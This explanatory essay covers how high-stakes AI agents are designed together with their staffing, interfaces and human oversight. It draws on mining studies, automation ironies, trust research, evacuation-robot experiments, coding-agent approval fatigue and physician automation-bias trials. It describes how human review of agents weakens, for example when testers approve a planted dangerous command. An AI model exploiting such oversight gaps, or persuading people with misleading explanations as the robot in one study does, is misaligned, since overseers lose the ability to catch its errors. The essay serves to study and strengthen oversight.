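# Designing High-Stakes AI Agents Together with Their Interfaces, Oversight and Accountability

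## What does it mean to design an AI agent together with the work around it?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out through software tools or machines. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model drafts a plan, calls a tool such as a database search or an order form, reads the result and picks the next step, continuing until it reaches the goal or stops. An advisory system recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. For example, advisory software for ambulance dispatch puts the nearest free vehicle at the top of a list and the dispatcher decides whether to send it, while an agent with the same information sends the vehicle itself.

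Errors are harder to catch and reverse when an agent acts than when it only advises. Wrong advice does harm only if somebody follows it, and that person may notice the mistake first, whereas a wrong action has already changed something by the time anyone reads about it. Some of these changes can't be undone, such as giving a patient the wrong drug or sending an ambulance ten minutes in the wrong direction. Errors also accumulate over a plan, because each step builds on the one before. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100, and never repairs a mistake, will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60 percent of the time. Even clerical actions can do harm. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, warned against letting an AI write patient histories straight into permanent records, because over enough patients the mistakes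 would severely affect lives.

Designing an AI agent together with the work around it means settling the staffing, rules, oversight and accountability along with the algorithm. That includes deciding how many patients one nurse covers, what the screen shows, which actions wait for approval and who is on call at night. In safety-critical work, where an error can injure or kill, trained people share tasks across teams and shifts, follow legal and professional rules, and answer for the result. Such work includes emergency response, medicine, air traffic control and military targeting. The agent's operator is the professional who directs or supervises it, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use and sets the staffing, rules and permissions around it. Human oversight means monitoring the agent's work with the ability to correct, stop or overrule it.

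### Longwall coal mining

The idea that a technology and the work around it need to be designed together comes from British coal mines. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a centre for social research in London, was looking for ways to raise output in the newly nationalised industry. Eric Trist was a social scientist at the Institute, and Ken Bamforth, who trained there, had been a miner. Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that the mines had mechanised but productivity had not kept pace, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent.

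In 1951, Trist and Bamforth published an analysis of the longwall method of coal mining. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had run the whole cycle of work themselves. The longwall method replaced these groups with a large workforce that used machines along a long coal face, with each man doing one task. No group completed the whole cycle, so supervisors had to coordinate the work, and by Trist's account their supervision became coercive. A podcast episode on the paper, Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, describes a technical change that broke up the social structure of the workers it should have helped.

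Bamforth had also found an exception in one seam of his old colliery in South Yorkshire, where miners using modern equipment had formed groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran their own affairs. Output there was high, and absence and accidents were low. The regional coal board feared that such groups would weaken its managers' control, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. Trist nevertheless developed a concept from the episode that he named the socio-technical system, which means people, organisation, rules and technology seen as one working whole whose results depend on how the parts fit.

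Trist, Higgin and colleagues later published figures from the Durham coalfield. *Alternative Work Organizations* compares two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men worked as a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated tasks and shifts by their own system.

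The separate pay explains much of the trouble on the conventional face. Cutters earned by the yard and did not mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and set the roof supports with little thought for the men who had to move the equipment on the next shift. Whoever was left with the extra work got paid for it, so nobody had much reason to object. About a third of the men's time went on side work and waiting, and roughly three-quarters of that was work one group had made for another. The shared-pay face had almost none of this work.

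Adjusted for its poorer haulage, the conventional face reached 78 percent of its estimated potential output, while the single team reached 95 percent. Men on the conventional face missed 20.0 percent of their shifts, including 6.8 percentage points due to accidents. The single team missed 8.2 percent, including 3.2 points due to accidents. Supervisors on the conventional face spent their days haggling over a price list of 170 items. The single team's list had only seven, which left its supervisors more time for safety.

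Trist and colleagues cautioned that comparing one pair of coal faces can show the direction of the effect but not its size. Unlike the other workforce, the men of the single team had chosen one another and their pay rewarded finishing the whole cycle, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rotation, pay or the choice of workmates. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the machinery alone determined output and accidents. The National Coal Board did not dispute the results, but it had other priorities and did not spread the method.

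### Bainbridge's ironies

The Durham miners worked at the coal face by hand. When Tavistock researchers moved on to chemical plants and power stations around 1960, they found workers who stood outside the process, monitoring and adjusting it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what that position demands of a person. She based her argument on industrial plants, flight decks and other researchers' experiments, and reported no new experiment.

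A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks with little planned support. The designer's own errors remain in the system, and the operator now has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. After months of watching a screen, an expert may overcorrect like a beginner and then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people acquire and keep it by using it. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

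Operators also need to know what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once has had no such time and acts on minimal information. Such an operator lacks what researchers now call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

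Monitoring is difficult because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, as vigilance experiments had shown by 1950. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log helps little, since people can write numbers down without taking them in. Bainbridge thought another difficulty was more serious. Plant owners install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She called the operator's task impossible, because the operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and the owners bought the computer because they did not trust human judgement.

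Her last irony is that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at handling failures.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and on whether the process can stop. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Engineers call the result a safe state, meaning a condition that a machine can enter on its own to limit harm when control is lost or no one answers. An aircraft in flight cannot stop this way. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested a short spell of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She also wanted automation to fail obviously instead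 of masking a fault by compensating for it. It should make decisions by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. The US Federal Aviation Administration later adopted a similar rule in its design standard, which requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation, on the ground that nobody can sustain awareness of a system passively.

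Not all of this carries over to AI agents unchanged. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas an agent that asks for permission every minute keeps its operator busy. The risk then is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, nearly all of them sound. The "impossible task" also depends on the computer applying rules that someone has fully specified. A language model does not work from such rules, so its operator may well know something relevant that the model has missed, but also has no rulebook to check the model against. The experiments that Bainbridge reviewed gave mixed results on automation. In one, computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In another, an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator, though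 manual control had been better on a simple task.

### One sepsis agent, four different jobs

An operator still sees and practises more or less of the work depending on which parts the machine has taken over. Engineers long described the degree of automation with a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, which runs from a computer that offers no help, through one that acts once a person approves, to one that acts and disregards the person. A single scale cannot show that a machine does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set the level of automation for each separately.

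Suppose a hospital buys an agent that monitors patients for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Delayed treatment is associated with worse outcomes. The hospital chooses how many functions to hand over to the agent, but the algorithm that estimates each patient's risk is the same in every case. If the hospital hands over only the first function, the agent gathers the data and the risk estimate stays switched off.

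| Functions handed to the agent | What the agent does | The nurse's job | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Gathers pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results on one screen | Reads the figures and judges who is getting worse | On a busy night nobody looks at the screen |
| Acquiring and analysing | Also estimates the risk of sepsis and sends alerts | Sorts the alerts and chooses whom to visit | Patients without an alert get less attention |
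| Acquiring, analysing and deciding | Also proposes tests, fluids and an antibiotic | Reviews the proposal with a physician | They approve fluids that the patient's weak heart cannot take |
| All four | Also places the orders under a standing protocol, unless someone cancels within ten minutes | Watches for orders that should not go ahead | Nobody sees the order in time |

A nurse who reads the raw figures all night maintains situation awareness by doing her job. She sees the blood pressure drop, connects it with yesterday's operation and expects the patient to be in danger by morning. If she only cancelled orders, she would have to work all this out from scratch, within ten minutes, whenever an order looked odd.

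The settings also differ in how they expose her to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it or to miss what the system did not flag. With alerts, the main risk is that she will miss a patient the system did not flag. Ready-made treatment proposals also make it tempting to agree with the system when she shouldn't.

A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens, as when the agent proposes an antibiotic and waits. If the agent instead places the order and leaves ten minutes for a veto, the human is on the loop, meaning that the agent acts and a person can step in. Usage varies, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which a person can review and steer the agent while it works. A hospital can also mix the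 two, for instance by letting the agent order blood tests freely but requiring a signature for every drug. An agent's operating envelope is the set of limits within which it may act without asking.

Interviewees in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* described healthcare agents that handle far less than all four functions. "We don't like autonomy here," one interviewee said. The agents mostly give tightly limited assistance and leave interpretation and intervention to clinicians.

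Staffing matters even when the agent only sends alerts. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a sepsis workflow that the hospital system NewYork-Presbyterian was considering, in which alerts go to a physician assistant who typically covers 200 patients a shift and has time to check only some of them. As an invented example, suppose 10 of the 200 patients develop sepsis, and the algorithm flags 8 of them and 19 of the others, for a total of 27 alerts. An assistant who has time for 12 visits and takes the alerts in random order will reach three or four of the septic patients on average. Adding a second assistant would raise that to about seven. A more sensitive algorithm that flags 9 of the 10 would barely help, because one assistant would still reach fewer than four. Halving the false alarms would raise the average to between five and six. In this ward, a second assistant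 helps more than either improvement to the algorithm, though a ward that can already check every alert would gain nothing from more staff.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that models like the four functions may not describe what operators do in complex real systems, where the outcome depends on more than how a person processes information. The sepsis example partly supports them. A hospital can't use the four functions to work out how many patients one assistant can cover, or whether a junior nurse will dare to cancel an order that a senior physician's protocol has triggered. The model is useful for describing what a machine takes over, but much less useful for predicting how the ward will then perform.

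### The claim about AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply the socio-technical tradition to AI. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, revised eight rules of thumb for socio-technical design with AI in mind. One revision concerns transparency. Many guidelines treat it as a feature of the software, but Herrmann also wants colleagues to help explain an AI system's behaviour, and expects good organisational practice to make up for some of the technology's shortcomings. Another revision would let people interrupt an AI process and control it closely for a while without shutting it down entirely.

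*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review that connects decades of automation research to present-day agents, argues that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. A developer who adds an approval button to an agent and leaves the rest to the user does much the same as the designer Bainbridge described, who left the operator with whatever tasks could not be automated.

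Researchers in Danish projects on teams of drones take a strong form of the opposing position, arguing that interfaces, oversight and evaluation matter as much as the algorithm for AI agents. Few people would deny that these things matter, but testing whether they matter as much as the algorithm requires two kinds of comparison: some, like the one in Durham, that hold the technology constant and change the work around it, and others that improve the algorithm and leave the work alone. Some evidence favours keeping people involved. Several studies cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that agents with a person in the loop outperformed fully autonomous ones. But those agents did computer tasks, not emergency medicine, and a person who reviews an agent's work may also add little or make the result worse. In those cases, a deployer would do better to spend the money on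 a better algorithm or a narrower operating envelope than on another reviewer.

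## How do professionals come to trust an agent, and when is that trust misplaced?

Another reviewer is worth paying for only if that person looks closely, and people look less closely at a system they trust. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is in a given situation. A nurse with calibrated trust in a sepsis agent lets its routine blood test orders go through but checks an order for fluids when the patient has a weak heart. She will miss errors if she trusts the agent too much and waste time redoing correct work if she trusts it too little.

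### Lee and See's account

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied research on trust between people to machines. They defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent (human or automated) is likely to help them in an uncertain situation where they have something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or signing the order the software has prepared.

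Professionals' reliance on an agent depends on how much they trust it, but also on their workload, their self-confidence and the effort of switching it on. A nurse with too many patients may sign whatever the agent proposes even though she doubts it. Her manager, who sees only the signatures, might conclude that she trusts the agent too much and send her on a course about its mistakes, when she needs a colleague to share the shift.

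Lee and See grouped the grounds for trust under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. For example, a nurse may have seen a sepsis agent flag dozens of patients who turned out to be ill, which is evidence of performance. She may also know that it depends on laboratory results and so falls behind when the laboratory is slow. If its designers built it for adults and she has just moved to a children's ward, she can learn little from its record with adults about how well it will work there.

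Trust that has only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. In a study by Shoshana Zuboff that Lee and See cite, operators of newly computerised plants began with trial and error, then came to understand the technology, and ended with something like faith. A language model has no such rulebook, so its users have trouble understanding it, and their trust depends heavily on its track record.

Overtrust, or trusting a system beyond its capabilities, leads people to rely on it when they shouldn't. In 1995, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before running aground. Distrust leads people to reject automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

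A person can also have the right amount of trust in an agent on average but trust it too much on some tasks and too little on others. Lee and See therefore distinguished resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, from specificity, which is whether trust is tied to particular functions and moments. An operator who is 95 percent confident in everything an agent does has poor resolution if the agent is nearly perfect at blood tests and unreliable at fluids.

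Misplaced trust does not seem to come from a trusting temperament. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but wanted more research.

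### When checking pays

Even a careful operator has reason to check less as an agent improves. Let p be the chance that an action contains an error, c the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if nobody finds it, and k the cost of a check. A check saves p × c × L on average, so it pays when

p × c × L > k

Suppose that c is 0.6, L is £1,000 and k is £10. If the agent errs in 5 percent of its actions, a check costs £10 and saves £30 on average. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, the same check saves only £0.60. The break-even error rate is about 1.7 percent, and below it an operator who stops checking every action is using time sensibly.

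Operators don't know the error rate p, so they have to estimate it from their own checks. At the break-even point, only one check in 100 finds an error. An operator would need about 300 checks in a row without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that point. Few people count that carefully, and an update to the underlying model can suddenly change the rate. Someone who has stopped checking won't learn of the change until an error has caused harm.

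The rule also uses an average loss, which can mislead when a few errors are catastrophic. If one error in 50 costs £1 million and the rest cost £1,000, the average loss is about £21,000, and a check is worth making again even at an error rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, the £1 million error happens only once in 50,000 actions, so most operators will never have seen one and will judge the stakes by the ordinary mistakes they remember.

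Errors also cluster. An agent that errs in 0.1 percent of its actions overall may make all its errors in the 2 percent of cases that involve patients with failing kidneys, for example. Its error rate there is 5 percent, so checking is worthwhile only in those cases. An operator who knows this can check one action in 50 and find as many errors as a colleague who checks them all. Errors can cluster in time too. If a faulty laboratory feed corrupts a hundred orders in a row, catching the first one may prevent the other 99, which makes that check far more valuable than the formula implies.

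The value of c also varies. Attention drops when there is little to find, and trials that gave doctors deliberately wrong advice have examined how much professionals miss. A reviewer may also overrule a sound action. If that happened once in 100 checks and cost 1,000 each time, it would double the cost of checking. The nurse spends her time on the check while the patient bears the loss, so she and the hospital may differ on which checks are worthwhile at three in the morning.

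### Air traffic controllers and their tools

Air traffic controllers need to know where a tool's errors cluster, and fieldwork from Project Bluebird describes how they find out. In that project, the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents to control aircraft. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) watched controllers at work in two UK operations rooms, observed trainees on simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers, averaging about an hour.

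One tool used by air traffic controllers predicts when two aircraft will come closer together than the rules allow. A controller who wanted an aircraft to climb could face a long list of possible conflicts, and one estimated that at least half had never been conflicts. Controllers needed skill to weed those out. Another controller judged 90 percent of what a tool did to be "spot on" but said of the rest, "I've been caught out here before."

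Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for this knowledge of where a tool is more and less reliable. Controllers acquire it with the other members of their watch, a group that keeps the same shift pattern. They observe one another, swap tips and talk about why a shortcut works. Different watches end up using the same tools somewhat differently.

A later paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), describes what controllers do when they doubt a tool. They recognise edge cases in which they or a colleague have seen it go wrong. They also draw on what they know about how it works, for instance that conflict detection relies on the clearances controllers have issued, and compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

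Trust between controllers works in a similar way. Controllers leave more unsaid with a colleague they know well, and use shortcuts that get aircraft through faster and save fuel. With someone newly qualified, they spell out their intentions and keep to the formal procedure. They still start with some trust in a new colleague, because every controller must train for a specific sector of airspace and pass a validation before controlling it. UK controllers must also spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep that validation.

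Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfect, as long as controllers can tell when to doubt it. Their evidence supports this for the tools now in use, but their study of practice was small and did not measure whether controllers' trust matched the tools' accuracy. A controller who dismisses too many alerts looks just as expert as one who dismisses the right ones until a dismissed alert turns out to be real.

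Users could find it harder to learn where an AI agent is reliable. They get daily practice at handling errors when a tool is wrong one time in ten, but a tool that is wrong one time in a thousand may fail in a situation no one on shift has met. An update may also change where the agent fails. Cross-checking against other tools helps only if they do not share the agent's faulty data. Procter and Rouncefield share Bainbridge's concern about fading skills, which they apply to controllers who only supervise an agent while it runs the sector. They suggest that controllers rotate roles and keep doing some of the controlling by hand.

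### The evacuation robot

People who first meet a machine in an emergency have no past experience with it to learn from. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on how they behave. The experiment took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the participants, mostly students, did not know it was about emergencies.

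In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each participant to a conference room. It took some people into the wrong room first and went round in circles before reaching the right one. While participants filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was marked with exit signs.

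The main comparison had 26 participants. Half had seen the robot guide well and half had seen it guide badly, and all 26 followed it. The researchers then tried three variations on another 16 people. In one, an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down, and in another, the robot pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit.

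The result became a standard example of overtrust, but the evidence for it is limited. Even if only 80 percent of people would follow a robot that had just guided them badly, everyone in a group of 13 would do so in about one of every 18 experiments. The participants also may not have believed the fire was real. Wagner, one of the researchers, noted in his slides for *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that realism scores were low and that few people had noticed the exit sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' other suggestions that the students may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. Smoke in the hallway they had entered through also gave them a reason to go another way, whether or not they trusted the robot.

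These explanations matter because the experiment measured reliance, which can occur without trust. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, treats the share of people who follow the robot as a measure of their trust in it, but a student may also follow out of politeness. Wagner's slides include an example of this difference, from a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. Of the 15 students who said afterwards that they had considered it might be carrying a bomb, 13 had let it in.

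Experiments on screens gave nearly the opposite result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, with a robot guide if they wanted one. After the robot guided them poorly in the first round, the share who reported trusting it fell by 53 percent, and their reported trust closely matched whether they used the robot again. But participants had to notice the failure first. In pilot tests, some followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

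Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 online participants in a simulated office, with about 60 in each of eight conditions. In some conditions a single robot led the way, and in others stationary robots directed participants from one robot to the next. In half of the conditions, a crowd ran towards a different exit.

| Situation | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
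|---|---|---|
| One robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| One robot leads, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Several robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Several robots point, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

The 2016 participants made their choice alone, and these figures suggest that other people's behaviour can matter more than the robot's track record. But the figures come from a simulation, without physical cues such as the smell of smoke. The same team began physical trials, and *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) reported that nearly seventy people had taken part. The trials were meant to record how evacuees move, and the paper does not give the share who followed the robot, so it neither confirms nor overturns the earlier result.

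Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) also found overtrust in a quite different task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, they asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, and found participants reversing their judgements when a robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random. The experiments show that people sometimes follow a machine they have good reason to doubt. How often they do so depends heavily on the setting, so the 26 out of 26 should not be read as a general rate, least of all for professionals who use the same system every day.

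### Programmers and coding agents

Software developers were the first profession to use AI agents on a large scale, and they use the same one every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval. Use of full auto-approval rose from roughly 20 percent of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

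Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

People may become complacent and stop reading an agent's requests after hundreds of harmless ones. Anthropic favors a different explanation, that experienced users move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. On this view, they move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", in the terms used for the sepsis agent, and direct their supervision better.

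The interruption rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one at the prompt without interrupting the agent. With auto-approval on, the user can stop a bad command only by interrupting, so the rate could rise even if users were catching fewer errors. Also, not every interruption is a correction. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Safety depends on the catch rate, the share of an agent's errors that its overseers notice and correct in time, which the usage records do not contain.

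Later data from the same company favour the complacency reading, at least for permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of them. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while the text of one request was changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which shows approval fatigue. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default instead of asking the user.

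Anthropic was explaining a change to its own product. The testers also had less reason to read carefully than a developer at work, because their own projects were not at risk. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Users examined plans more closely, rejecting 39 percent of those the agent presented for approval. Some of those users may have just changed their minds, but reading a plan is a good use of attention because one decision settles many later actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found a similar division of labour, with people making about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it.

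In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert in the task, each instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. When something went wrong, experts still reached a verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. This fits the idea that people who know the work can safely delegate more of it. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because an AI model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent, and correcting the agent is also one way to rescue a troubled session.

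Developers seem to supervise plans with some care but individual commands with very little. That is reasonable if dangerous commands are rare and something else will stop them, but it is risky when the user is the only safeguard. Experience may also explain less of the rise in auto-approval than it appears to. Some people were changing a default setting they disliked, and those who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it.

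Errors in coding are also unusually easy to find and undo, because a developer can run the program, test it and restore an earlier version if it fails. Anthropic cautioned that the shift away from approvals may be slower, or look different, where verifying an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it. A physician can't try out a drug order before giving the drug to the patient. A hospital that copied the developers' habits would take on much more risk, because fewer errors would come to light and more of them would be irreversible.

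### Too little trust

Warnings about complacency can lead people to trust an agent too little. A ward that ignores a good sepsis alert because last year's version gave false alarms loses patients it could have saved, and the agent won't appear in any accident report. In the virtual office, a single bad detour by the robot led most people to follow the crowd instead, though the robot's exit was just as near.

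An explanation can raise people's trust in a machine without making the machine more reliable. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested messages from a robot that had already made a mistake. With no message, 12 percent of people followed it against the crowd. When it asked people to follow "because I am a robot", 25 percent did, although that difference could have been chance. When it claimed to know the closest exit, 44 percent followed. Both exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message gave people no good reason to choose the robot's. A deployer who measures success by how many operators accept an agent's proposals would count such an explanation as an improvement.

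Some distrust is hard to classify as justified or misplaced. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants doubted a robot adviser's moral authority even when its advice agreed with their own view. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. If the robot's advice was sound, they undervalued it. But they were still willing to use it as one source of information among several, which may be about the right level of trust in an adviser whose moral judgement nobody has shown to be reliable.

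### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some ethicists object to the idea of calibrating trust in a machine. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. It treats trust as a moral relationship in which a person accepts being vulnerable to someone who then owes them honesty, commitment and respect. Software can't owe anything, so on this view people trust the institutions, professionals and accountability arrangements behind it. Calling the software trustworthy can hide the people responsible. It also makes distrust look like a fault to correct, even though a community that has suffered surveillance or discrimination may have good reason for it.

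Defenders of calibration can reply that when two aircraft are converging, a controller still has to decide whether to believe the alert, and needs to know how often such alerts are right. The controller has to make that judgement even if it is called "reliance" or "confidence". This reply holds for an operator deciding in the moment, but not for a patient, who never chose the agent, cannot check it and can only rely on the hospital.

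Lee and See's account leaves some room for institutions, since they note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, often without knowing the individual. The controllers trust a newly validated colleague in the same way. Good test scores published by a developer don't give an agent that standing. To give operators comparable grounds for trust, a deployer could require the agent to qualify separately for each ward or sector, and again after every update. Someone would have to design those tests, which would need to measure the operators' trust as well as the agent's accuracy.

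## Does a professional who reviews an agent's work catch its errors?

An operator with well-calibrated trust in an agent knows when to look closely but can still miss the error. Reviewers sometimes pass wrong actions and sometimes challenge sound ones. Signal detection theory measures these two mistakes separately. The hit rate is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer challenges, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions that the reviewer challenges. The catch rate can't exceed the hit rate, because a challenged error is caught only if someone corrects it in time.

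Suppose an agent places 1,000 drug orders, of which 20 are wrong, and a pharmacist reviews them all with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The pharmacist catches 12 of the wrong orders, misses 8 and challenges 49 of the 980 sound ones. About four out of five challenges are therefore mistaken, even though the pharmacist passes 95 percent of the sound orders.

Both rates depend on the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong orders from sound ones, and on the threshold, which is how suspicious an order must look before the reviewer challenges it. In the standard model, the suspicion that sound orders arouse follows a bell curve, and wrong orders have a curve of the same width with a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve,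 then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For the pharmacist, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. With the same d′, a different threshold would give quite different results:

| When the pharmacist challenges an order | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong orders caught (of 20) | Sound orders challenged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it looks plainly wrong | 33% | 1% | 7 | 10 |
| As in the example | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 |
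| If anything looks odd | 80% | 14.5% | 16 | 142 |

Telling reviewers to be more careful may only move them down this table. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, reviewers need a higher d′, which could come from more time, better evidence or knowledge of where the agent tends to fail.

Whether the review helps also depends on what happens after a challenge. If the pharmacist replaced every challenged order, and chose wrongly whenever the agent had been right, she would correct 12 orders and spoil 49, and accuracy would fall from 98 percent to about 94 percent. If a challenge only leads to a phone call to the physician, most of the 49 sound orders will go through late but unchanged. If all 12 caught errors are corrected, the review improves accuracy as long as it spoils fewer than about a quarter of the sound orders challenged. Improving accuracy is harder when the agent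 is better. If only 2 orders in 1,000 are wrong, the same pharmacist catches about one of them and still challenges 50 sound ones.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included critically evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got sound recommendations for every case, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

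Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received partly wrong advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

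No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial also can't show that the course was useless, since every participant had taken it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 paper by the same team, tested a possible remedy. In the study, 72 trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also received a nudge, which consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the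 recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

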